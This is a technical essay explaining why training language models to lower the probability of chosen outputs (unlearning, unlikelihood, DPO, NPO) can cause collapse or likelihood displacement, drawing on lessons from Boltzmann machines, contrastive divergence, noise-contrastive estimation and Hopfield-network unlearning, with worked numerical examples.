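# Why training a language model to make outputs less likely can break it: lessons from energy-based models

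## Objectives that raise and lower probability

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers train it mostly by adjusting its parameters to make human-written text more likely. Some training methods also make chosen outputs less likely. Developers use them to stop a model from repeating itself, to remove private or copyrighted text that it has memorised, and to steer it away from answers that human raters judged worse. These methods sometimes cause a model to produce gibberish, give less probability to the answers its developers wanted, or produce only a handful of different outputs.

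Energy-based models, an older family of systems, share much of the same mathematics. Since the 1980s, researchers have trained them by raising the probability of data and lowering that of other samples, and have documented in some detail how this training fails and how to fix it. Their findings may explain what goes wrong in language models, or the resemblance may be only formal. Determining which is true requires some notation.

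### From scores to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the text so far, it computes one number for each token in its vocabulary. This number, the logit, is an unnormalised score and can take any value. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, divide the computation into two steps: a neural network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and a matrix with one row per token converts that embedding into logits. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

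$$p(v) = \frac{e^{s_v}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{u} e^{s_u}$$

Here $s_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $Z$ is the normaliser, or partition function, which is the sum of the exponentiated logits over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add to one.

If a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, the normaliser 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to all three logits leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The probabilities must sum to 1, so any probability A loses goes to B and C. The same holds for a vocabulary of any size, and much of the disagreement about the failures concerns where the lost probability goes.

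For an answer of several tokens the model multiplies. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{T} p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before the $k$-th, and $\pi$ is the usual letter for the model as a whole. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Even fluent answers have tiny probabilities on this measure: a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, give about 0.00003. Nearly all of a model's probability for a given prompt thus lies on answers that appear nowhere in its training data.

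### The two phases of the gradient

Training moves the parameters a small step along a gradient, the direction in which some quantity rises fastest. For ordinary training that quantity is the log-probability of the token that actually came next, which is $\log p(y) = s_y - \log Z$. The first part differentiates to $\nabla s_y$. For the second, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla \log Z = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_v e^{s_v}\,\nabla s_v = \sum_v p(v)\,\nabla s_v$$

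and so

$$\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla s_y - \sum_v p(v)\,\nabla s_v .$$

The gradient of $y$'s log-probability is the gradient of $y$'s score minus the average gradient of all the tokens' scores, weighted by the model's probabilities. The first term, called the positive phase, raises the score of the observed token. The second, called the negative phase, lowers the score of every token, including the observed token, in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it.

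If each logit could move independently, the push on the observed token $y$ would be $1 - p(y)$ and the push on any other token $v$ would be $-p(v)$. When B is the observed token in the example, the pushes on A, B and C are −0.67, +0.76 and −0.09. A gets most of the downward push because it is the most likely token. Averaged over many examples, the push on a token equals its frequency in the data minus its probability under the model, so the two phases of ordinary training cancel once the model matches the data.

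Maximum-likelihood training computes both phases exactly at every position of a training text. The negative phase sums over the whole vocabulary, perhaps tens of thousands of tokens, but the model has already calculated a logit for each token to make its prediction.

### Why a softmax model is an energy-based model

An energy-based model assigns a number, the energy, to each possible configuration of whatever it describes, and defines probability by

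$$p(v) = \frac{e^{-E(v)}}{Z}.$$

An energy-based model assigns higher probability to outputs with lower energy, in proportion to $e^{-E(v)}$. Setting $E(v) = -s_v$, where $s_v$ is the logit of token $v$, gives the softmax formula, so a softmax over tokens is an energy-based model whose energies are the negative logits. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, use this identity to treat classifiers and large language models in one framework. The two-phase gradient also applies to energies, with its signs reversed. Training lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of outputs the model would produce.

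The practical difference lies in the normaliser. For a model of images, $Z$ is an integral over all possible images, which nobody can compute, so researchers estimate the negative phase from samples, which they must first find a way to draw. A language model that gave a single energy to each whole sentence would have the same problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and sentences of 20 tokens, its normaliser would have about $10^{94}$ terms. Language models avoid this by normalising one token at a time, which makes both learning and sampling exact. However, as Dai and Du point out, the per-token scores no longer derive from one energy over the whole text, and the network must be flexible enough to make up for that.

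Ordinary language-model training therefore has no negative sampler that could go wrong, because the downward push comes from the model's own distribution and is computed exactly. A method that lowers the probability of chosen outputs adds another downward push. Its targets are picked by a person, a dataset or a rule, and they may not be the outputs that the model's own negative phase would have pushed down. Any lessons from the history of energy-based models would apply to this added push.

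### Four losses that push down

A loss is a quantity that training minimises. The table applies several losses to the three-token example. A is always the unwanted token, and B is the wanted token in losses that have one. The entries show how each loss pushes the logits.

| Training signal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood on B | −0.67 | +0.76 | −0.09 |
| Gradient ascent on A | −0.33 | +0.24 | +0.09 |
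| Unlikelihood on A plus likelihood on B, equal weights | −1.33 | +1.24 | +0.09 |
| DPO with B preferred to A, before weighting | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| NPO on A, first step | −0.33 | +0.24 | +0.09 |

Every row adds to zero. Only ordinary likelihood pushes C down, and C stands for all the outputs on which nobody has passed judgement.

**Gradient ascent** comes from unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model behave as though part of its training data, the forget set, had never been there. Retraining from scratch without that data would do it but usually costs too much. Gradient ascent instead runs the ordinary prediction loss backwards on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write it as a loss to minimise:

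$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts $x$ and texts $y$ in the forget set, and $\theta$ is the parameters being trained. Minimising this loss reverses both phases. It lowers the score of the unwanted token and raises the scores of all tokens in proportion to their current probability. The increase also applies to the unwanted token, so the net push on A is −0.33 rather than −1. The loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero.

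**Unlikelihood training** began as a cure for repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that when their baseline model always chose the likeliest next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their loss at position $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in C_t} \log\left(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

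where $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$ and $C_t$ is a set of tokens to penalise. In the basic version $C_t$ holds every token that has already occurred in the text, except the correct next one. Welleck and colleagues multiply this loss by a weight $\alpha$ and add it to the ordinary loss $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ on the correct token $x_t$. They noted the family resemblance themselves, listing energy-based models among the methods that raise the scores of true examples and lower those of negative ones.

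Differentiating the penalty for a single token $c$ gives the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by the odds $p(c)/(1-p(c))$. The penalty again runs both phases in reverse, while the likelihood term runs them forwards for the correct token. Ordinary training pushes down the logit of a bystander $v$, a token that is neither correct nor penalised, by $p(v)$. The penalty pushes it up by $\alpha\, p(v)\, p(c)/(1-p(c))$. With $\alpha = 1$, the upward push is larger when the penalised token has more than half the probability, as A does in the example, so C rises although no data supports it. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) attributes the poor results of token-level unlikelihood to its tendency to make irrelevant tokens more probable.

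**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** works on pairs. For a prompt $x$, raters have judged one answer, $y_w$, better than another, $y_l$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback: maximise a reward $r(x,y)$ that stands for the raters' judgement, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage. A parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model that solves this problem has a known form:

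$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, the chance that a rater picks $y_w$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and drops out. What remains is a loss on the model's own probabilities. It is easiest to write with the log-ratio of an answer, which records how far training has moved the answer's probability from its starting point:

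$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss compares the log-ratios of the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\big]$$

The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer's log-ratio grows relative to the rejected answer's.

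A training step follows $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, multiplied by a weight that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. (Without the weight, Rafailov and colleagues report, the model can degenerate.) Suppose both answers are single tokens. Each of the two gradients then contains the same negative phase, because both tokens come out of the same softmax, and the subtraction removes it:

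$$\nabla \log p(y_w) - \nabla \log p(y_l) = \nabla s_{y_w} - \nabla s_{y_l}$$

The loss does not directly change C's logit, but C's probability can still change because the normaliser changes. For example, a step of half a unit takes the logits from 2, 1, 0 to 1.5, 1.5, 0, which raises C's probability from 0.090 to 0.100 even though its logit is still 0.

The $Z(x)$ in the derivation is a sum over whole responses and cancels for every pair, but the softmax normaliser is a sum over tokens, and its gradient cancels only where both answers continue the same text. In longer answers, any opening tokens they share contribute nothing to the gradient. At the first token where they differ, the cancellation works as in the single-token case. After that, each answer has its own context and normalisers, so the two phases apply as usual to the preferred answer's tokens and in reverse to the rejected answer's.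 Dai and Du correctly describe DPO as a contrastive objective in which the partition function, meaning the sum over responses, cancels, but this does not imply that DPO on long answers leaves every bystander token unaffected.

**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** is DPO with the preferred answer removed. Zhang and colleagues proposed it for unlearning, where there is text to forget but often no better text to put in its place:

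$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,\rho(y)\big)\big]$$

The average runs over the forget set, as in gradient ascent, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in DPO. NPO has no second answer to cancel the normaliser's gradient, so it reverses both phases, as gradient ascent does. Unlike gradient ascent, NPO gives each example a weight, which equals 1 at the first step and shrinks as the text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

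### Three failures and four explanations

The most obvious failure is that the model starts producing gibberish. Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent alone to remove invented author biographies from a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The model's general ability soon fell to zero and its answers stopped making sense, which they call catastrophic collapse.

Likelihood displacement is harder to notice. Razin and colleagues define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the preference loss improves. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

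In mode collapse, the model produces only a few of the many acceptable answers, though every output may be acceptable. Rafailov and colleagues mention it briefly as one problem that the penalty for diverging from the reference model should prevent.

One cause need not cover all three. Researchers have offered four explanations, which are compatible in places and part ways in others:

1. The preference loss depends only on the gap between two answers, so it can improve while both become less likely.
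2. When training pushes an output down, the softmax hands most of the freed probability to whichever output was already likeliest.
3. The preferred and rejected answers share internal representations, so a push against one drags the other down with it.
4. The rejected answers come from some source other than the current model, so the downward push lands on outputs the model would rarely produce.

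## How energy-based models choose what to push down

In 1985 David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published a learning rule for the Boltzmann machine, an energy-based model whose units each take one of two values, here +1 and −1. Every pair of units has a weight $w_{ij}$. A configuration $x$, meaning a value for every unit, has the energy

$$E(x) = -\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

plus a bias term for each unit, which can be ignored here. A positive weight lowers the energy of configurations in which the two units agree. For this energy the two-phase gradient becomes

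$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto \langle x_i x_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle x_i x_j\rangle_{\text{model}}$$

where the angle brackets stand for averages. The first average is the correlation between two units in the data. The second is their correlation when the network runs freely and produces configurations in proportion to its own probabilities.

### Why learning stops

Suppose a network has two units, which agree in 90% of the data. Their correlation in the data is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The network's own correlation is $\tanh w$, which is 0 when the weight $w$ is 0 and rises with it. When the weight reaches about 1.10, the network's correlation is also 0.8, and its units agree 90% of the time, as they do in the data. The two correlations then cancel, and learning stops.

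If we replace the free-running samples with a fixed set of negatives, such as pairs of coin flips, whose correlation is 0, the update is 0.8 at every step, whatever the weight, so the weight never stops growing. When it reaches 3, the units already agree 99.8% of the time. Fixed negatives that look more like the data can do worse. If the units agree in 95% of the negative pairs, the correlation is 0.9 and the update is −0.1, so the weight falls without limit until the network almost never produces the agreeing pairs that make up 90% of its data.

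The Boltzmann rule avoids both outcomes because its negatives change with the network, but those negatives are hard to obtain. Researchers draw them with a Markov chain, which makes small random changes to a configuration and, in the long run, visits each configuration in proportion to its probability. They usually use Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unit, or one block of units, given the values of all the others. A chain's mixing time, the number of steps before its state barely depends on its starting point, can be very long. *An Analysis of Contrastive Divergence Learning in Gaussian Boltzmann Machines* (Williams and Agakov, 2002) attributes the practical problems of Boltzmann learning at least partly to the need to run the chain to equilibrium in the negative phase.

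Much of the later work uses the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), which is easier to sample from. It has one layer of visible units for the data and one of hidden units, with weights only between the layers, so a Gibbs step can redraw a whole layer at once.

### Short chains that start at the data

Hinton's contrastive divergence (2002) starts a chain at a training example, runs it for only $k$ steps, often just one, and uses the result as the negative. (CD-1 runs one step and CD-10 runs ten.) If the model already matched the data, a training example would be a fair sample from the model, and it would still be one after a few steps, so the two phases would cancel, as they should. If the model does not yet match the data, a few steps may not produce a fair sample, as a small example shows.

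Suppose seven states lie in a row. All the data are in state 1, which has energy 0. States 2 to 6 each have energy 5 and form a barrier. State 7 never occurs in the data, but it has energy −3.

1. The model's probabilities are proportional to $e^{-E}$, which is 1 for state 1, about 0.007 for each barrier state and 20 for state 7. State 7 therefore has 95% of the probability.
2. An exact negative phase would raise the energy of state 7 with weight 0.95 and that of state 1 with weight 0.05.
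3. Contrastive divergence starts its chain at state 1. Each step can move the chain only to a neighbouring state, and a chain accepts a climb of 5 units of energy with probability $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. After one step, nearly every negative is still state 1.
4. The positive phase lowers the energy of state 1 and the negative phase raises it by almost the same amount. The update is close to zero, so training seems to have converged.
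5. State 7 is six moves away. A chain of five steps cannot reach it, and a much longer one will rarely get across the barrier. The update never contains a term that raises its energy.

State 7 is a spurious low-energy region, one to which the model assigns high probability although no data support it. Such regions arise easily because configurations share weights, so lowering the energy of the data also lowers the energy of other configurations with some of the same features. Dai and Du point out that short chains stay close to where they start, so training with them rarely corrects minima far from the data.

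*Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines using Approximations to the Likelihood Gradient* (Tieleman, 2008) kept the short runs but changed where they start. In its method, persistent contrastive divergence, each chain resumes from where it stopped at the previous update. Each update changes the model only slightly, so a chain that was close to the model's distribution before the update should still be close afterwards. In the example, once a persistent chain reached state 7, it would stay there, and each update would raise that state's energy until the chain left.

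Tieleman tested this on a problem small enough for exact training, using models of 25 units and patches of 5 by 5 pixels from images of handwritten digits. Persistent chains reached an average log-likelihood of −5.15 on test patches, the same as training with the exact gradient. Pseudolikelihood, an older method that trains the model to predict each unit from all the others, reached only −5.35. On whole digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images, persistent chains also beat CD-1 and CD-10. An RBM trained with CD-1 produced samples that were not recognisable digits, though some vaguely resembled a three. The advantage of persistent chains took time to appear, and on outlines of horses, a larger problem, CD-10 did better within the time allowed. Tieleman conjectured that persistent chains would eventually overtake it.

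All of these methods worked best with some weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, even on artificial data with unlimited examples, where there was no risk of overfitting. Tieleman attributes this to chains mixing faster when weights are small. The best penalty strength fell as the sampler improved, from about 0.0003 for CD-1 to about 0.00013 for CD-10 and 0.000025 for persistent chains.

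### Training on biased negatives

Contrastive divergence also has a theoretical flaw. When updates follow the gradient of a function, each small enough step improves that function, so training cannot return to weights it has left. Tieleman (2007), in *Some investigations into energy-based models*, showed that contrastive divergence does not follow the gradient of any function. Sutskever and Tieleman (2010), in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, proved this for CD-1 in RBMs with binary units and constructed a penalty on the weights (a regularisation function) that makes training cycle forever.

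They designed that penalty to cause cycling and call it counterintuitive, so the proof shows that cycling is possible but is no reason to expect it in ordinary use. Yuille's *The Convergence of Contrastive Divergences* (2004) had already given conditions under which the method converges to the right solution. Some short chains also follow the gradient of a proper objective. Dai and Du show that a single Gibbs step from the data would give the gradient of pseudolikelihood, provided the step redraws one randomly chosen variable.

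Contrastive divergence departs from its stated aim partly because it omits a term from the gradient. The negatives depend on the weights, so the full gradient includes a term for how they shift when the weights change. Hinton judged this term negligible and left it out. In *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*, Du, Li and colleagues (2021) measured it in deep networks trained on images, found that it was not small, and made training more stable by restoring it.

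In practice, training can also make a model worse. Fischer and Igel (2010), in *Empirical Analysis of the Divergence of Gibbs Sampling Based Learning Algorithms*, trained RBMs on artificial datasets to study cases where the log-likelihood of the data, which training should raise, steadily falls. This happened with contrastive divergence, persistent chains and a faster variant of persistent chains, mostly when the data were hard for an RBM to learn. *Investigating Convergence of Restricted Boltzmann Machine Learning* reports that the likelihood typically rises at first, then falls unless some regularisation prevents it.

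We would expect a rise followed by a fall if the sampler gets worse during training. Early on, the weights are small, so the chains mix quickly and the negatives are nearly right. With all weights at zero, CD-1 gives the exact gradient. As the weights grow, mixing slows and the error in the negatives increases, while the true gradient shrinks because the model is getting closer to the data. Eventually the error can be larger than the gradient, and further updates then move the model away from the data.

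Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, measured the mixing time directly. In their main experiments on MNIST, they trained RBMs with 500 hidden units for about 200,000 updates. Each chain used to generate negatives started from random noise, so its starting point contained no information about the data, and ran for a fixed number of steps between 10 and 10,000. The mixing time grew throughout training, exceeding 10 steps after about 1,000 updates and 500 steps after about 10,000. After about 100,000 updates it exceeded 10,000 steps, so even the longest chains were too short to mix.

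Once that happened, the models learned the sampling procedure along with the data. A model trained with chains of $k$ steps produced its best images after about $k$ steps of sampling and worse ones after that. With $k = 10$, recognisable digits appeared within 10 steps, in the right proportions, but longer sampling produced far too many 1s. The distribution defined by the model's energies was a poor match for the data. Decelle and colleagues saw the same pattern across nine datasets.

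With ten steps in each case, the starting point of the chains during training also affected what the model could generate. After training with CD-10, which starts each chain at a training example, a chain that began from random noise produced no digits, even after 100,000 steps. The standard explanation is that contrastive divergence lowers the energy in a separate region around each training example and leaves high energy barriers between the regions. A model trained with persistent chains did produce digits, but only after very long sampling.

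The CD-10 model nevertheless scored well on log-likelihood, and Decelle and colleagues conclude that likelihood alone cannot show whether a model generates well. However, they had to estimate the likelihood with annealed importance sampling, which approximates the normaliser by moving gradually from a simple distribution to the model's. *Investigating Convergence of Restricted Boltzmann Machine Learning* reports that this estimate can fail to detect a falling likelihood. If the sampling misses a spurious region, the estimated normaliser is too small and the estimated likelihood too high, so the CD-10 model's true likelihood may have been lower than its score.

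We can sample exactly from a language model without running a Markov chain, so slow mixing isn't a problem. Any lesson for language models must come from the other problem, negatives that miss the outputs to which the model assigns high probability.

### Negatives drawn from noise

Noise-contrastive estimation draws its negatives from a noise distribution $p_n$ that the researcher chooses, without running Markov chains. It trains the model to distinguish data from noise. It has two forms.

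The binary form shows the model one sample at a time. It treats the logarithm of the normaliser as one more number to learn, $c$, so that the model's log-probability is $\log p(x) = -E(x) - c$. If there are $\nu$ noise samples for every data point, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a given $x$ is data:

$$P(\text{data} \mid x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + \nu\, p_n(x)}$$

Training adjusts the energy and $c$ together to make this classifier as accurate as possible. If $c$ is too low, $p(x)$ is too large everywhere, so the classifier labels too much noise as data. The loss on those mistakes pushes $c$ back up. If the model is flexible enough to fit the data, $c$ settles at $\log Z$.

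Coin-flip negatives sent the weight of the two-unit network to infinity, but the same coin flips work as noise here because the push on each sample now depends on the probability the classifier currently gives it of being data. The data push the energy of $x$ down in proportion to $1 - P(\text{data} \mid x)$, and the noise pushes it up in proportion to $P(\text{data} \mid x)$. Suppose there is one noise sample per data point and the model has reached the correct distribution. Each of the two agreeing configurations then has probability 0.45 in the data and 0.25 in the noise, so the classifier gives it a 64% chance of being data. The downward push is 0.45 × 0.36 and the upward push is 0.25 × 0.64. Both are 0.16, so learning stops. Fixed negatives can therefore give the right answer, as long as the strength of their push changes with the model.

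The ranking form hides one data point $x_0$ among $K$ noise samples $x_1, \dots, x_K$ and trains the model to pick it out. The probability of a correct choice is

$$P(x_0 \text{ is the data point}) = \frac{e^{-E(x_0)}/p_n(x_0)}{\sum_{k=0}^{K} e^{-E(x_k)}/p_n(x_k)}$$

If the ranking form is written with the model's full probabilities, a factor of $1/Z$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. The factor cancels, so training with the ranking form doesn't require computing the normaliser $Z$ or give an estimate of it.

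The cancellation matters most when the output depends on an input, as with answers to a prompt. Each input then has its own normaliser, so the binary form would need a separate $c$ for each. *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* (Singh, Tu and Sindhwani, 2023), which trained energy-based models to control robots, notes that the binary form then finds the right distribution only if the models are already normalised for every input. The ranking form has no such requirement. DPO has a similar structure, with a single rejected answer as the negative.

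Dividing by $p_n$ corrects for the distribution the negatives were drawn from. Without this correction, the best-fitting model makes $e^{-E(x)}$ proportional to $p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_n(x)$, so an output that is common in both data and noise can score no higher than one that is rare in both. Singh and colleagues proved that implicit behaviour cloning, an earlier objective for robot control that omits the correction, gives the wrong distribution in general, even with unlimited data. They offer this as the reason several other groups had found the method unstable.

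Even with the correction, the choice of noise has a large effect in practice. If the noise is easy to tell from the data, the classifier succeeds almost immediately and the gradients become tiny, long before the model has learned any detail. Singh and colleagues addressed this by training a second, simpler model alongside the first to supply harder negatives. Sampling from the second model takes little compute, and its probabilities can be computed exactly, so the correction still applies.

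Dai and Du bring these methods under one formula. Each of them lowers the average energy of the data and raises the average energy of samples from some distribution $q$, the negative sampler:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\left[\nabla E(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\nabla E(x)\right]$$

Where $q$ differs from the model's own distribution, the update differs from the likelihood gradient. The table is adapted from theirs.

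| Method | Negative sampler $q$ | Difference from the model's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | The model itself | None |
| Contrastive divergence | A few chain steps from the data | Stays near the data |
| Persistent chains | A few chain steps from the last negatives | Lags behind the model |
| Pseudolikelihood | Data with one variable redrawn | Changes one variable at a time |
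| Binary noise-contrastive | Data and noise, weighted by the classifier | Vanishes only once the model fits the data |
| Ranking noise-contrastive | Noise, weighted by the model's score over $p_n$ | Depends on the noise and on $K$ |
| Adversarial training | A second network that learns to imitate the model | Depends on how well that network keeps up |

More training does not close the gap for contrastive divergence or pseudolikelihood, because the researcher has decided in advance how the negatives are chosen. Adversarial training can close it, but requires training two networks against each other.

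### Unlearning in Hopfield networks

All the methods in the table push up on data while they push down on negatives. Research on Hopfield networks shows what happens when the downward push acts alone. A Hopfield network has $N$ units, each with value +1 or −1, and stores a set of patterns called memories. Each unit repeatedly takes the sign of the weighted sum of the others, which lowers the energy until the network settles into a local minimum. If the network starts from a damaged version of a memory, it should settle into the intact one.

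The weights come from Hebb's rule, which adds the products $\xi_i \xi_j$ over all the stored patterns $\xi$ and divides by $N$. This is the data term of the Boltzmann rule, applied once with no negative phase. Recall breaks down beyond about $0.14N$ random patterns. The network has spurious minima even below that limit, and many of them are mixtures of several memories.

John Hopfield, David Feinstein and Richard Palmer proposed a remedy in 1983. According to *Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks*, they noticed that a network released from random starting points settles preferentially into mixtures and other spurious states. So they let it settle in this way, took the resulting state $\sigma^*$, and weakened the weights that supported it:

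$$w_{ij} \leftarrow w_{ij} - \frac{\epsilon}{N}\,\sigma^*_i \sigma^*_j$$

with $\epsilon$ a small step size. Later authors often call this dreaming, after a theory published in the same issue of *Nature* that dreams serve to remove unwanted memories. It amounts to a negative phase with the network's own output as the negatives. But storage is already over by this point, and no data term remains to balance the subtraction. The Boltzmann rule stops by itself when the two correlations match. Unlearning continues for as long as someone runs it, so the result depends on the dose.

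Benedetti, Carillo and colleagues (2023), in *Eigenvector dreaming*, measured how the amount of unlearning affects memory in simulated networks of 400 units, averaging over 50 networks. They tracked the stability of the least stable memory, which is positive when every memory is a resting point of the network. It started negative, rose above zero with more unlearning, peaked, and then fell below zero again, so that at least one real memory was no longer a resting point. Unlearning could make every memory stable up to a load of about $0.59N$ patterns, about four times as many as Hebb's rule alone can store. At higher loads, no amount of unlearning did so.

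The best dose was also well below the one that maximized stability. Benedetti and colleagues found that networks of 1,000 units storing 400 patterns repaired damaged memories best at the dose where the last memory had just become stable.

Their analysis of the weight matrix helps explain the curve. Before unlearning, the weights reinforce some patterns of activity much more strongly than others. Each unlearning step mostly weakens the strongest one, which levels them out and helps the weaker memories survive. Once they are level, further steps weaken all of them together. In a simplified version that Benedetti and colleagues could solve mathematically, with fewer than $0.5N$ patterns, the weights shrink to zero. The stability measure doesn't show this, because it divides by the overall size of the weights and stays flat while they shrink.

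Gradient-ascent unlearning, when used alone on a language model, also comes after training on data and pushes probabilities down with nothing to oppose it. But it targets text that a person has listed, whereas a Hopfield network unlearns the states it falls into most readily, whether or not anyone wanted them.

Later researchers have changed both what unlearning pushes down and how it balances that against pushing up the stored memories. Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*, studied a version that subtracts the network's correlations at high temperature, where probability spreads over a great many configurations. The idea is that these correlations contain plenty of information about spurious states and very little about the real memories, so subtracting them does less damage to the real memories. Their theory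 and simulations both suggest that this suppresses spurious memories and improves recall, though the strength of the subtraction still has to be tuned. *Dreaming neural networks* (2018) instead pairs unlearning with reinforcement of the stored memories. Performance improved as this "dreaming" went on, and a few cycles were enough for most of the gain.

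## How energy functions collapse, and what stabilised them

Even with good negatives, training fails if nothing raises the energy of wrong answers, or if training never stops raising it. Researchers ran into both problems when they moved from Boltzmann machines, whose energies have a simple fixed form, to deep networks, whose energy surfaces can take almost any shape.

### Flat surfaces and margins

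Suppose a model has to learn from examples that $y = x^2$. It gives every pair $(x, y)$ an energy, and its answer for a given $x$ is the $y$ with the lowest energy. The simplest loss is the energy of the correct answer, so training only pushes that energy down.

Training only by lowering the energy of correct answers works for some forms of energy function but not others. If $E(x,y) = |G(x) - y|$, where $G$ is a neural network, then for any $x$ the energy is a V-shaped function of $y$ with its lowest point at $G(x)$. The slopes of the V are fixed, so training can bring the correct answer's energy to zero only by moving the lowest point there, which leaves every other answer with higher energy. If $y$ also passes through a network, so that $E(x,y) = \lVert G(x) - H(y) \rVert$, both networks can learn to output the same constant for every input. In this collapsed solution, every pair has zero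 energy, so the loss is as low as possible even though the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Preventing collapse requires a loss term that raises the energy of wrong answers, but not every such term is enough. The perceptron loss subtracts the lowest energy of any answer from the energy of the correct one. It is zero when the correct answer has the lowest energy, but also when the energy surface is flat and all answers tie. The loss therefore allows collapse, although it doesn't push training towards it. Adding a margin rules out the flat surface by requiring the correct answer's energy to be at least $m$ below that of the lowest-energy wrong answer.

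In the table, $E^+$ is the energy of the correct answer and $E^-$ is the energy of the wrong answer with the lowest energy, except in the last row, where $E^-$ is the energy of a sampled negative.

| Loss | Formula | Value on a flat surface at zero | When the push stops | Effect of adding 10 to both energies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $E^+$ | 0 | Only at a floor on the energy | Rises by 10 |
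| Perceptron | $E^+ - \min(E^+, E^-)$ | 0 | When the correct answer is lowest | None |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\, m + E^+ - E^-)$ | $m$ | At a gap of $m$ | None |
| Logistic | $\log(1 + e^{E^+ - E^-})$ | 0.69 | Never, but it fades as the gap grows | None |
| Square-square | $(E^+)^2 + \max(0,\, m - E^-)^2$ | $m^2$ | At $E^+ = 0$ and $E^- \geq m$ | Changes |
| Linear difference | $E^+ - E^-$ | 0 | Never, and it does not fade | None |

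The margin guarantees that the correct answer has the lowest energy only if the hinge loss compares it with the lowest-energy wrong answer. If that wrong answer's energy is at least $m$ higher than the correct answer's, so is every other wrong answer's. If the loss uses a different wrong answer, it can reach zero while a third answer, which it doesn't include, has lower energy than both.

### Losses that depend only on a difference

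If the correct answer has energy 1 and the wrong one has energy 3, the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-2}) = 0.127$, and its gradient pushes the two energies apart with a force of 0.119 each. Adding 10 to both energies, giving 11 and 13, changes neither the loss nor the forces, because the loss depends only on the difference between the energies. The square-square loss with a margin of 4, by contrast, rises from 2 to 121.

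If these are the only two answers, the shift does no harm, since the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 before and after. But if a third answer keeps its original energy, the first two lose probability to it.

Training alone can also cause such a shift. Suppose both energies depend on one shared parameter, with $E^+ = \theta$ and $E^- = 3\theta$. Raising $\theta$ from 1 to 2 widens the gap from 2 to 4 and cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018, but it also doubles the energy of the correct answer. Similarly, the DPO loss doesn't change when both log-ratios shift by the same amount.

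Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, met this drift in deep networks trained on images. Their loss was the linear difference. The gap between data and negatives held steady while the energies themselves wandered to values too extreme for the computer's arithmetic. They added a penalty on the size of both energies:

$$\mathcal{L} = E^+ - E^- + \alpha\left[(E^+)^2 + (E^-)^2\right]$$

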